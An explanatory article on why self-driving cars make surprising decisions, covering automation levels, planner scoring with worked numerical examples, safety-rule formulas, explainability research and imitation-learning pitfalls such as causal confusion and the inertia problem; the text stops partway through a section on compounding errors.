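# Why self-driving cars make decisions people do not expect, and how those decisions are explained

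## What a self-driving system decides and why people may not follow it

A self-driving car has computers that can steer, brake and accelerate without a person's help, at least on some roads and in some conditions. The software decides where the car will go next several times a second, and people in or around the car sometimes cannot tell why it made a decision, or they believe a wrong explanation. In tests by Motional, a company that develops driverless cars, one car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver (an employee who sits at the wheel of a test car, ready to take over) blamed the cone, but the car kept stopping after researchers removed it. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) traces the stops to the car's experimental planner, the part of the system that chooses where the car goes over the next few seconds. The planner was responding to a stopped vehicle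 that did not exist. A planner produces a trajectory, which is a planned path with a position and a speed for each moment.

### Who is driving

Explaining why a car did something odd starts with knowing whether software or a person was responsible for driving it. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions, so no human has to watch the road. Driver assistance also steers and brakes, often for long stretches, but a human driver remains responsible and must supervise. If a car using driver assistance swerves, an investigator therefore has to find out what the driver saw and did as well as what the software computed.

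The engineering body SAE International sorts cars into six levels by how much of the driving they leave to a human. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both while the driver watches. From Level 3 upwards the system counts as an ADS, though at Level 3 a person must still take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no backup driver because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, but it works only within set limits. A Level 5 system would have no such limits, but no company runs one. Product names don't reliably indicate the level. For example, the "Full Self-Driving" package that Tesla sells to car owners has been a Level 2 system, which the owner must supervise. Level 2 is also the level most people are likely to encounter. About half of the new cars sold worldwide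 in 2025 had it, according to International Energy Agency figures in Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*.

A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. For a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers, this domain includes a fixed service area. Mynet's *Robot Taksiler Nerelerde Yaygın* (2026) describes how companies map this area to the centimetre and keep the cars inside it. When a car cannot continue normally, it needs a fallback, such as stopping, pulling over or requesting help. The help comes from remote assistance staff, who respond to the car's requests or suggest a path, usually without steering it. Some of a driverless car's decisions therefore depend partly on a person's response, and a record of such a decision is incomplete without that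 response.

In late 2026 most of these cars are in the United States and China. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Tesla serves riders in Texas and Florida. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that the number of automated Teslas registered in Texas rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November. The register does not show whether a car is in service or has a safety employee on board (Tesla Mag, *Robotaxi au Texas*, 2026). Amazon's Zoox is a smaller American competitor. The main Chinese operators are Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, which also work in the Gulf states. Europe has mostly trials.

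The number of robotaxis worldwide is uncertain. Dnews cites an International Energy Agency figure of about 8,000 in 20 cities, which looks low. Waymo had 3,871 cars when it recalled its whole fleet in June, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), and Pony.ai had 2,768 at the end of September, according to DoNews' *小马智行Q3 Robotaxi收入同比增165.4%*. WeRide had passed a thousand early in the year. A total of 8,000 would leave only a few hundred for Baidu, Tesla and everyone else.

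### What "logical to the machine" means

A planner compares possible actions and selects the one with the best score. Calling a decision "logical to the machine" means only that the action scored best given what the system perceived, what it predicted other road users would do, and how much weight it gave each of its goals.

An invented example shows how such a score can conflict with common sense. Suppose a planner compares two trajectories on an open road. Driving on earns 10 points for progress and loses 1,000 points times the estimated probability of a collision. Stopping earns nothing for progress and loses 3 points for discomfort. If the probability is 0.1 per cent, driving on scores 10 − 1 = 9 and stopping scores −3, so the car drives on. If the estimate rises to 2 per cent, driving on scores 10 − 20 = −10, so the car brakes. The choice changes at 1.3 per cent. A passenger who sees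 an empty road would not expect the car to brake, even though the planner has calculated the scores correctly.

Real planners use far more than two terms. In some of them, a neural network has learned from data how to rank the options, so no engineer ever wrote the weights down. "Goal" then describes what the network tends to choose, rather than a line of code that someone could look up. To introduce the subject, Tomov's article invites readers to imagine a car that could report "exactly what it was thinking", but the car computes estimates and scores and does not reason consciously.

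Many vehicles also have a separate emergency-braking function that can override the planner. The best score explains the planner's choice, but what the car actually did may need a second explanation.

### Four ways a decision can puzzle an observer

One possibility is that the system misread the scene. It may have detected a nonexistent object, missed a real one, or located a pedestrian correctly but predicted the wrong movement. In the invented example, the system makes the 2 per cent estimate when the road is actually empty. The result is phantom braking, or braking for a hazard that does not exist. The planner responded correctly to the scene it was given. Trying to fix the fault by making the planner less willing to brake would also weaken its response to real obstacles.

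The system may also have read the scene correctly but weighed its goals badly. If the 2 per cent estimate is correct but the penalty for a collision is 100 points instead of 1,000, driving on scores 8, and the car carries on towards a real hazard. Bad weighting is hard to tell from misreading from the outside, and sometimes the manufacturer does not separate them either. After Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in May 2026, the company told the US government that the cars may do so by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", according to the filing as quoted by Freedom Bunker. That is a weighting fault, but the same sentence continues with "and/or" and names a failure to recognise the construction zone, which is a misreading. It does not establish which fault led each car into the closed lanes.

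A car can also take the right action for the wrong reason, and then nobody may notice that there is anything to explain. In another of Motional's tests, the car stopped every time it came near a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed it was responding to the cyclist properly. Tomov reports that the car did detect the cyclist, but that the experimental planner was not basing its decisions on the detection and a backup safety system was doing the braking. Infobae's *El MIT creó un sistema para descifrar el razonamiento* (2026) reports that the planner had picked a trajectory that would have ended in a collision, and that emergency braking cut in once the car was already too close. Either way, the correct stops were poor evidence that the planner was working. They depended on a last-moment backup, which leaves much less room for error than a planned stop.

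Finally, the choice may have been sound, but the observer lacked information that the car had. A Waymo car carries lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), radar, cameras and microphones, while a passenger in the back seat may have a poor view of the road ahead. If the car brakes for a child hidden from the passenger by a parked van, the passenger sees what looks like phantom braking. The missing information can also be a company rule. Waymo took its cars off freeways in all its markets in November 2026, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that this could significantly change the routes the cars are able to take. A rider who doesn't know about the rule may wonder why the car passes an open on-ramp and drives slowly through side streets. Missing information is the most comfortable explanation for a company to offer because outsiders can seldom refute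 it, but it needs support from the sensor record like any other explanation.

### Faithful explanations, counterfactual tests and recalls

A faithful explanation names what caused the decision, not just something that sounds plausible. "It stopped because it saw the cyclist" was plausible but false as an account of the planner. Eoin Kenny, the lead researcher on the study behind the two Motional cases, told MIT's news office that explanations in high-stakes settings must not be potentially misleading, Infobae reports. His team's module, CW-Net, makes the last stage of the planner work only through named concepts such as "close to cyclist", so the concepts on the display are also the ones that determine the trajectory. A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the road. If the car stops because the system falsely detects a stopped vehicle, a faithful explanation will name that vehicle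 even though it does not exist.

Testers usually check an explanation with a counterfactual test, in which they change one thing in the scene or the network and see whether the decision changes. Removing the traffic cone was such a test. It showed that the stop did not depend on the cone, but it could not show what caused the stop. If a cone and a falsely detected vehicle were each enough to make a car stop, the car would still stop when either one was removed, and a tester who removed them one at a time would wrongly rule out both. Testers therefore have to change suspected causes together as well as separately.

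Much of the public evidence about these decisions comes from a third source, software recalls. In a software recall, a manufacturer formally reports a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and issues a software update to fix it. A recall filing is stronger evidence than a press statement because the law requires the company to file it. But it is still the company's own account, usually a few sentences long, and companies seldom publish the logs and scores that others would need to check it.

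### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Engineers need the most detail because they have to change the system. When a car brakes, they need to know whether the detection, the prediction or the weighting caused it, since each calls for a different repair. In *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026), Kenny adds that live explanations let engineers use ordinary driving to test the system. Without them, engineers would be left wondering why the car stopped.

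A safety driver needs to predict when the planner will fail. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) start from the problem that opaque planners make this hard. The driver has to be able to understand an explanation at a glance, and its value depends on what the driver does next. Once Motional's driver learned that the planner was not acting on the cyclist, the driver became more careful around the cyclist, and later analysis showed that the caution was justified.

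Passengers can use the same short explanation, but they can do much less in response. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so an explanation mainly helps its passengers decide whether to sit still, call the company or get out. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) surveys designs that inform the people in the car through light, sound and text, and lists public acceptance among the benefits. Treating acceptance as a benefit is risky, because a soothing message raises it whether or not the message gives the car's actual reasons, and passengers cannot tell whether it does.

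Investigators work after the event and need the causal history of the action. The survey describes a "responsibility gap" when nobody can establish whether the automated system or a human was at fault for a crash, and a "liability gap" over who should compensate the injured. To close either gap, investigators need more than a sentence on a display. They need the recorded sensor data, the trajectories the planner considered and rejected, any intervention by a backup system and any messages from remote staff.

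Regulators have to predict how self-driving cars will behave. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The ban stands until Waymo demonstrates that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. An accurate account of why three cars entered one closed stretch of Route 101 would help the department, but it would not be enough, because the department also has to judge whether the same cause could send a car into another coned-off stretch with a layout that no Waymo car has encountered.

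## How sensor data become a manoeuvre

A self-driving car turns sensor readings into movements of the steering, brakes and accelerator. In the older, modular design, separate programs do this in steps. Some find and track the objects around the car, others predict where those objects will go, and a planner chooses a trajectory for a controller to follow. Newer designs merge some or all of these steps into one neural network. The design matters when someone has to explain a decision, because engineers can record what one module passes to the next, but a merged network may have no such intermediate output to record.

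### From sensor readings to a list of objects

A modular system usually starts with data from several sensors observing the same scene. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the company's lidar measures the shape of the surroundings, its cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and its radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The cars also carry a detailed map, which leaves the computer more capacity to process whatever is new or moving.

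Perception software then identifies objects in the sensor data. Detection finds that something occupies a patch of road, and classification gives it a type, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. Tracking links detections over time, so that the software treats a cyclist in successive frames as the same person and can estimate their speed and direction. A mistake in any of these steps carries through to everything that follows.

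The planner receives a much simplified description of the scene. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner that Motional tested in traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. DriveIRL receives each road user as a type, a box with a position and an orientation, and a speed. It also receives the map, the intended route, the car's own motion and about a second of history. This format cannot represent a driver's wave or a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder, so the planner cannot respond to either.

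Omissions in what perception passes to the planner can be serious. The Motional planner failed to act on a cyclist that perception had detected. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) traces this failure to the planner's inputs, which had no suitable features for cyclists. The researchers could locate the fault there because they could compare what perception had found with what the planner used.

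### From objects to candidate trajectories

The system next predicts where other road users will be over the coming seconds. Some predictors are large neural networks, but DriveIRL's is simple. For other cars, it uses a standard formula for how drivers follow the vehicle in front, with a cautious setting so that it does not predict that stationary vehicles will speed up. It predicts that pedestrians will keep their present speed and direction. It therefore predicts that a person walking briskly to the kerb will step into the road, even if they intend to stop there. The car may brake in response, which will puzzle a passenger who saw the person slow down.

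A trajectory generator then produces candidate trajectories the car could follow. DriveIRL's engineers wrote this part by hand. It takes a range of constant accelerations, from hard braking at 5 metres per second squared to moderate acceleration at 1.5, and applies each one along the route ahead. If the car has drifted from the centre of its lane, the generator adds smooth curves that bring it back. It usually produces 50 to 150 candidates. A safety filter removes any candidate whose first part could leave the car without a safe way to continue.

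The planner scores the candidates that remain. For each one, DriveIRL computes features such as the time before a collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the sharpest change in acceleration, and how well the candidate continues the car's motion over the past second. A small neural network with about 88,700 adjustable parameters turns each feature into a score, multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds up the results.

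Phan-Minh and colleagues tested the importance of each feature by removing one at a time. Without the time-to-collision feature, the planner's collision measure in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.055, and its tailgating measure rose from 0.015 to 0.070. These figures probably overstate the danger on a real road, because the other vehicles in the simulation replayed recorded movements and could not react to the car. The results are evidence that the feature matters on average, but not that it decided any particular stop.

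Finally, the controller turns the chosen trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration. By then new sensor data have arrived, and the planner runs again. The car normally drives only the beginning of a trajectory before a newer one replaces it, so a manoeuvre that looks like one decision to a bystander may result from dozens of planning decisions.

### The selection rule of a learned planner

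The planner that Kenny and colleagues studied makes its choice in a way that they can write down exactly. Let s be the scene that perception has computed. An encoder H compresses it into a list of numbers, h = H(s). A generator G proposes candidate trajectories τ₁ to τₖ. Another encoder, E, combines the scene with each candidate, and a last layer, R, turns each combination into a single number, the reward:

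rᵢ = R(E(h, τᵢ))

The car drives the candidate with the highest reward.

The team trained the network on 80 hours of expert driving with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function under which the expert's actions score well. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) classes this method as a form of imitation learning, which trains a driving model to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded scenes. The simpler form, behaviour cloning, copies the expert's actions without inferring a reward function.

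DriveIRL's training shows how the method works. For each recorded scene, the network gives every candidate a reward r, and a formula converts the rewards into probabilities. The probability of the human's trajectory, τ*, is

P(τ*) = exp(r(τ*)) / Σ exp(r(τ))

where the sum runs over all the candidates. With only two candidates, and rewards of 2 for the human's trajectory and 1 for the other, the human's trajectory gets a probability of 73 per cent. Training adjusts the network to push that figure up. The team also reduced the influence of scenes that the network already handled well. A scene in which the human's trajectory has a probability of 90 per cent counts for a hundredth of its normal weight, and one at 50 per cent counts for a quarter, so training concentrates on the scenes that the network gets wrong.

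Once the car is on the road, these probabilities no longer matter, because the planner picks the trajectory with the highest reward, however small its lead. The reward estimates only how closely a trajectory resembles what a human expert would do in that scene. Saying that "the car chose the safest option" is therefore a wrong explanation of this planner's manoeuvre, even when the manoeuvre was safe, because the planner did not rank its options by safety.

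### A worked example: the double-parked van

All the numbers in this example are invented. A car has stopped behind a double-parked van on a two-way street, and its planner compares waiting with going round the van through the oncoming lane. Let p be the predicted chance that the van moves off in the next few seconds. Waiting scores 6 if the van leaves, because the car gets a clear lane after a short delay, and −4 if the van stays. Going round scores 2 if the van stays, and −8 if the van pulls out while the car is alongside it. Weighting each outcome by its chance gives:

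wait = 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4

go round = 2(1 − p) − 8p = 2 − 10p

| Predicted chance that the van moves off | Score for waiting | Score for going round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | −1.2 | −0.8 | Go round |
| 30% | −1.0 | −1.0 | Tie |
| 32% | −0.8 | −1.2 | Wait |

A change of four percentage points reverses the choice. That change might come from the van's brake lights, from a person walking towards the driver's door, or from noise in the sensor data with no change on the street.

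If the prediction wavers around 30 per cent, this planner will start to pull out, pull back in and start again. Engineers can prevent that by rewarding consistency, for example by adding half a point to whichever action the car has already begun. A waiting car would then pull out only when p falls below 27.5 per cent, and a car that has begun to go round would give up only when p rises above 32.5 per cent. Between those values the car continues with what it was doing, so two identical cars with identical predictions can act differently because of what each did a moment earlier. An investigator who has only the scene at the moment of the decision cannot explain the difference. DriveIRL's feature for continuity with past motion can have a similar steadying effect. When the researchers removed that feature, DriveIRL's comfort score fell from 0.840 to 0.697.

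Changing the weights can also move the tipping point. If engineers subtract one more point from the score for going round, to discourage use of the oncoming lane, the tipping point falls to 25 per cent. The car then waits at 28 per cent, where it previously went round.

A learned planner produces one reward per candidate rather than setting out four outcomes like this, and the influence of the van's likely movement is spread across the network's parameters. Testers would have to vary the scene little by little to find the point at which the planner's choice changes.

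The example also depends on the generator proposing both actions. DriveIRL's candidates all return to the planned route, and its developers left lane changes out of the training data because they mainly wanted it to learn to follow traffic. A planner like this would probably have no candidate for going round a double-parked van. The car would wait, and nobody could tell from the scores why it did not go round, because the planner never scored that option.

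### End-to-end models

An end-to-end model is a single network trained to turn sensor data into a trajectory or into steering and braking commands. The case for it starts with the weaknesses of modular systems, where, as Atakishiyev and colleagues point out, errors pass from one module to the next and build up. A perception module might also use its capacity to measure a parked car very precisely when the planner only needs to know that the lane is clear. If developers train everything together, each part of the network adapts to what the final driving decision requires.

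Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, similarly argued in a post on X on 25 October 2025 that it is easier to learn human values from data than to write them into code, and that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are badly defined. *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (wallstreetcn, 2025) summarises the post. Teslarati reports that one of his examples was whether animals on the road intend to cross or stay put. This is hard to tell from a bounding box and a speed, but the animal's posture might help, and an end-to-end network can learn to use it.

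Nobody can read off the intermediate steps of a pure end-to-end model. After a modular car hits a van, an investigator can check whether the list of objects contained the van, whether the forecast put it in the right place and what score the planner gave to braking. A pure end-to-end model has no such list, only millions or billions of internal numbers, none of which necessarily corresponds to "van".

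Developers can recover part of what they lose by training the network to output recognisable objects as well as a trajectory. In hybrid designs, they keep separate modules but train them together to plan well. These outputs help with debugging, but they do not show what the trajectory depended on. A van on the display shows that the network had enough information to draw one, but the display and the trajectory may use different parts of the network.

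Atakishiyev and colleagues describe the choice between the designs as a trade-off between safety and explainability, with end-to-end models ahead on safety. That safety advantage is disputed. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo executive, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that a purely end-to-end design falls short of the company's safety standard for a service of its size. Waymo competes with companies that use such systems, and its post on end-to-end driving gives no crash figures comparing the two designs.

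### What the companies describe and leave out

Of the four companies considered here, Waymo gives the most detailed account. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design between modular and end-to-end. A network called the Sensor Fusion Encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces recognisable objects and embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network has learned for itself. A vision-language model, a network that works with both images and text, interprets unusual scenes from the cameras. A third network, the World Decoder, uses their outputs to predict the movements of other road users and generate trajectories. Waymo trains the whole chain together, as in an end-to-end model, but keeps the objects so that other software can check the result.

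The two encoders work at different speeds. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov explained that a fast one is needed when, for example, an object appears from behind a parked car and milliseconds matter. The vision-language model is too slow for that and poor at spatial reasoning, so it supplies hints instead. In Waymo's example, the model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route because a vehicle is burning beside the lane, even though the lane itself is clear. Waymo does not disclose how much weight the system gives such a hint relative to its other inputs. An investigator would need to know this if the hint were mistaken.

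Waymo first trains large "teacher" models, which cannot run in a vehicle in real time. It then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour, and these run in the car. A test of the teacher is therefore only indirect evidence about a decision on the road, because the student made that decision and may differ from its teacher in rare scenes.

Tesla has used an end-to-end network since version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Teslarati, the network's inputs are several cameras, navigation maps and data about the car's own movement. Tesla has also built tools for inspecting the network, including one that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions within milliseconds. Tesla says on its *AI & Robotics* page that advanced AI for vision and planning, with efficient hardware to run it, is "the only way" to a general solution. Outsiders cannot learn from this statement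 of strategy what the network rewards, or whether a separate check can reject its trajectory.

Wayve, a British company, sells its driving software to car makers, including Nissan. *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview with Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, by the investor Sequoia Capital, describes the company's aim as one large model that it can adapt quickly to each customer's needs. This makes the cars' decisions harder to explain, because two cars from different makers may share most of a network but differ in their sensors, tuning and any safety functions the car maker adds. A general description of the model therefore can't show whether a fault in one car is also present in the other.

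Nvidia, which supplies technology to other developers, describes Alpamayo 1.5 in *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026). The model takes in video, navigation inputs and the car's recent motion, and produces a trajectory and written reasoning. Because it is open, outsiders can run it and change its inputs, which they cannot do with Waymo's or Tesla's networks. Their results would apply to that release, but not necessarily to a version that a manufacturer has trained further and sells.

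These are all descriptions of designs, and none of them gives the candidates, scores or software version behind a particular manoeuvre.

### Rules that can overrule the planner

Many systems add a safety check to the learned planner, and the stage at which it runs affects how a decision appears in the records. DriveIRL's filter runs before scoring, so an unsafe candidate never gets a score. Waymo's validation layer checks trajectories that the main system has already proposed. Emergency braking may act later still, when the car is already following a trajectory, as in Motional's test with the cyclist.

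The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driver assistance technology company, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They note that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid a neighbour that swerves into it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash, and turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas.

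The simplest formula gives the minimum distance to the car in front on a single-lane road:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it begins to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

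The values in this example are invented but plausible. Both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), ρ is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. Then d = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

When the gap is smaller than d, the rules require a "proper response". During the response time, the car can move in any way that stays within the acceleration limit. It must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the car in front, provided that the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than B.

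This response can surprise a passenger. Suppose the gap is 30 metres, just above the minimum, and the car in front slows to 18 metres per second. The minimum rises to about 34 metres, more than the actual gap. A human driver would probably lift off the accelerator. A car that follows the formula literally must brake at 5 metres per second squared, as hard as any of DriveIRL's candidates. With these numbers, the braking lasts only about a quarter of a second. The passenger feels a sharp jab of the brakes for no visible reason, although every part of the system has worked as intended.

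The values chosen determine how often this happens. A higher B covers harder braking by the car in front but requires longer gaps. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as stationary, and the minimum distance in the example would grow to 54 metres, too long for traffic to flow normally. The paper recommends that regulators set the values, because they determine what one driver may reasonably assume about another.

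The full model also covers reckless cutting in, right of way, places with limited visibility, and the duty to avoid a crash if the car can do so without causing another. When two cars approach each other in one lane, both must be able to stop in time, and the one on the wrong side must brake harder. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a later formal verification study, contains safety theorems for this case and for cars travelling in the same direction.

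The rule for approaching cars also applies when the car goes round the double-parked van. Suppose it would do so at 5 metres per second while another car approaches at 10, with the same response time and acceleration limit as above. If the car on the wrong side must brake at 5 metres per second squared and the other at 3, the formula requires about 32 metres between them. With less than that, a safety layer built on the rule would reject "go round" even at p = 28 per cent, where that option has the better score, and the car would wait. Anyone who saw only the planner's scores would think the car had taken the worse option.

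Waymo's validation layer is harder to interpret than a formula. The company says the layer is independent and checks each trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". Waymo also describes it as AI-based, with techniques from reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) and generative AI. If part of the check is a learned network, nobody can recompute its result by hand. Waymo does not publish the limits the layer applies, how often it rejects a trajectory, or what the car does after a rejection.

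### What a safety layer cannot check

Such rules apply only to objects that the system has perceived, because it gets both the gap and the speed of the car in front from perception. If the system misses a stopped van, it has no gap to calculate, so driving towards the van does not break the rule. If it detects a van that does not exist, it has to brake for it under the same formula.

Smaller errors also matter. If the system in the 72-kilometre-per-hour example overestimates the speed of the car in front by 2 metres per second, the gap it requires falls from 29 metres to 24. The car can then follow too closely without the safety layer reporting a violation. The model's rule about limited visibility helps when the software recognises that a parked lorry hides part of the road, but not when the software fails to detect an object in plain view.

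Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately from planning errors. To reduce sensing errors, they propose that at least two independent subsystems be able to detect any object. If each subsystem missed one object in a thousand, and the misses were independent, both would miss only one object in a million. The misses may not be independent, however, because dense fog can weaken cameras and lidar together, and an unusual vehicle may be missing from the training data of both subsystems.

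The safety layer may also use information from the model it checks. In its 2025 account, Waymo says the World Decoder, which generates the trajectories, also produces signals for validating them, but Waymo does not explain how much the safety layer relies on those signals. When a car fails to brake for something in plain view, investigators should therefore start with the perception records. If the object is missing from them, the planner could have given a high score to a trajectory straight through it, and the safety layer could have approved that trajectory without breaking its rules.

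## How training can teach a car the wrong reasons

If a car fails to brake for an object that appears in its perception records, the fault may lie in what the planner learned. Imitation learning rewards a model for matching the recorded drivers, whatever cue it uses to do so. Suppose those drivers always slow down at a busy pedestrian crossing beside a red-brick building. A network that brakes for the building matches them as well as one that brakes for the pedestrians. The two networks behave differently only when the car reaches a similar building with no crossing, or a crossing with no such building.

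*CausalVAD* (2026) gives a hypothetical example. If other cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections, a planner may learn to slow down for the intersections themselves. It could then slow down at empty intersections and react sluggishly when a car brakes elsewhere. An observer would probably report these as two separate faults.

### Causal confusion

A model that learns to drive by imitating an expert can rely on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on what causes it. Researchers call this causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same video, but one has the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the rule "brake when the light is on" fits nearly every braking frame in the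 recordings. The rule fails on the road because the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the light is on. The network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians in front of the car, and it drives better even though it has less information.

The brake light example is a thought experiment. De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but also gave one version the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. The networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network given the number predicted the expert's moves in new demonstrations more accurately than the other network, but scored lower when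 it played.

Wang and colleagues compared two driving networks in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, only one of which received the car's recent path. That network had a lower prediction error on held-out recordings (0.834 against 0.989), but when the two networks drove, it had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38) and needed more interventions (2.94 against 1.30). The margins on the collision figures are wide, but the network did worse on every driving measure. A test that only compares a model's predictions with recordings can therefore rank the worse driver higher.

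*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for the most common way a car learns the wrong reasons. A network that sees the last few moments of driving can work out what the driver was just doing and repeat it. At ten frames a second, a driver who brakes for three seconds produces 30 braking frames, and repeating the previous action is right in all of them except the first, when the driver noticed the hazard.

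De Haan's team proposed to find the true causes by intervention. They trained one network that could run with any combination of its inputs masked. They then let versions with different masks act, or asked the expert what to do where the versions disagreed, and kept the combination that worked best. This amounts to a counterfactual test during training. The method worked in simple settings where the researchers had added the misleading input themselves. Finding an unknown one in camera images is much harder.

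Those results are old and come from networks far smaller than today's, but the problem persists. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner, on a public dataset of recorded drives. SparseDrive keeps a separate list of numbers for each road user it perceives, so the researchers could delete one road user at a time and measure how far the planned trajectory moved. They compared this with a score for whether that road user could physically matter, calculated mainly from its type, its time to collision and its overlap with the car's path. On average, relevant road users moved the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. In some individual frames, however, the most influential irrelevant road user moved it as much as a real cause did. So even if a planner responds mainly to relevant road users on average, an irrelevant one can still cause the particular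 stop that somebody has to explain.

The geometric score would be close to zero for a child standing still on the pavement, because the child is outside the car's path and not on course to collide with it. A careful driver would still slow down, so some of the influence that the audit counts as spurious may be reasonable caution.

When Guo and colleagues suppressed the suspect road users while SparseDrive was running, without retraining it, the planner's standard results changed by less than 0.1 metres. Those results mainly measure how far the plan lies from the human driver's path, so they barely reflect whether the planner has stopped relying on the wrong objects. This limitation also weakens the case for retraining methods such as *CausalVAD*, whose leading results come from the same kind of test. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) found a similar problem in GTRS, another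 current planner, where an internal feature for "car ahead" influences the score for obeying traffic lights.

### The inertia problem

A self-driving car can learn from recordings of driving that a stopped car should stay stopped. In those recordings, a car that is standing still is nearly always still stopped a moment later. At ten frames a second, a 30-second wait at a red light produces 300 frames, and the driver pulls away in only one of them. A network that receives the car's speed as an input can therefore learn that low speed means no acceleration. The car may then stay where it is when the light turns green, and its passengers will look for a hazard that explains the wait.

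*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) measured this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The researchers counted the test drives that failed because the car had not used the throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose as the training data grew from 2 hours to 100, because the extra hours contained more waiting and the same link between low speed and no acceleration.

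A network needs to know its speed to judge how hard to brake, so removing the speed input is not a good solution. The team instead trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image as a second task, which forced it to pick up visual cues such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light. In an unfamiliar town and new weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but only from 54 to 56 per cent in regular traffic. The team still saw cars that failed to restart.

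They also trained two networks on the same ten hours of data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the examples. One network collided more often, and the other tended to stop when there was no danger. No one could have predicted from the training data alone which car would stop needlessly.

Recent work shows that planners still rely too much on the car's own motion. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes this to designs that mix the car's speed and motion into the camera data early, which lets the planner ignore the scene. It proposes processing the two separately and combining them late. Guo and colleagues mention other developers who hide the car's motion during training, or delete the vehicle ahead, so that the network cannot rely on either.

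*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that a planner can get competitive scores using only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions, with no view of the road. Adding a vision-language model has improved results in simulated driving, but according to the paper, it remains unclear whether the gain comes from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts through language. This recent work shows that the shortcut is still available and that common tests still reward it, but none of it reports how often a stopped car fails to restart.

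### How small errors compound

An imitation learner trains on recordings of human driving, but on the road it faces situations that result from its own decisions. Human drivers mostly keep near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge. If the car drifts a little, the view becomes slightly unfamiliar, the network's next decision is more likely to be wrong, and the car drifts further.

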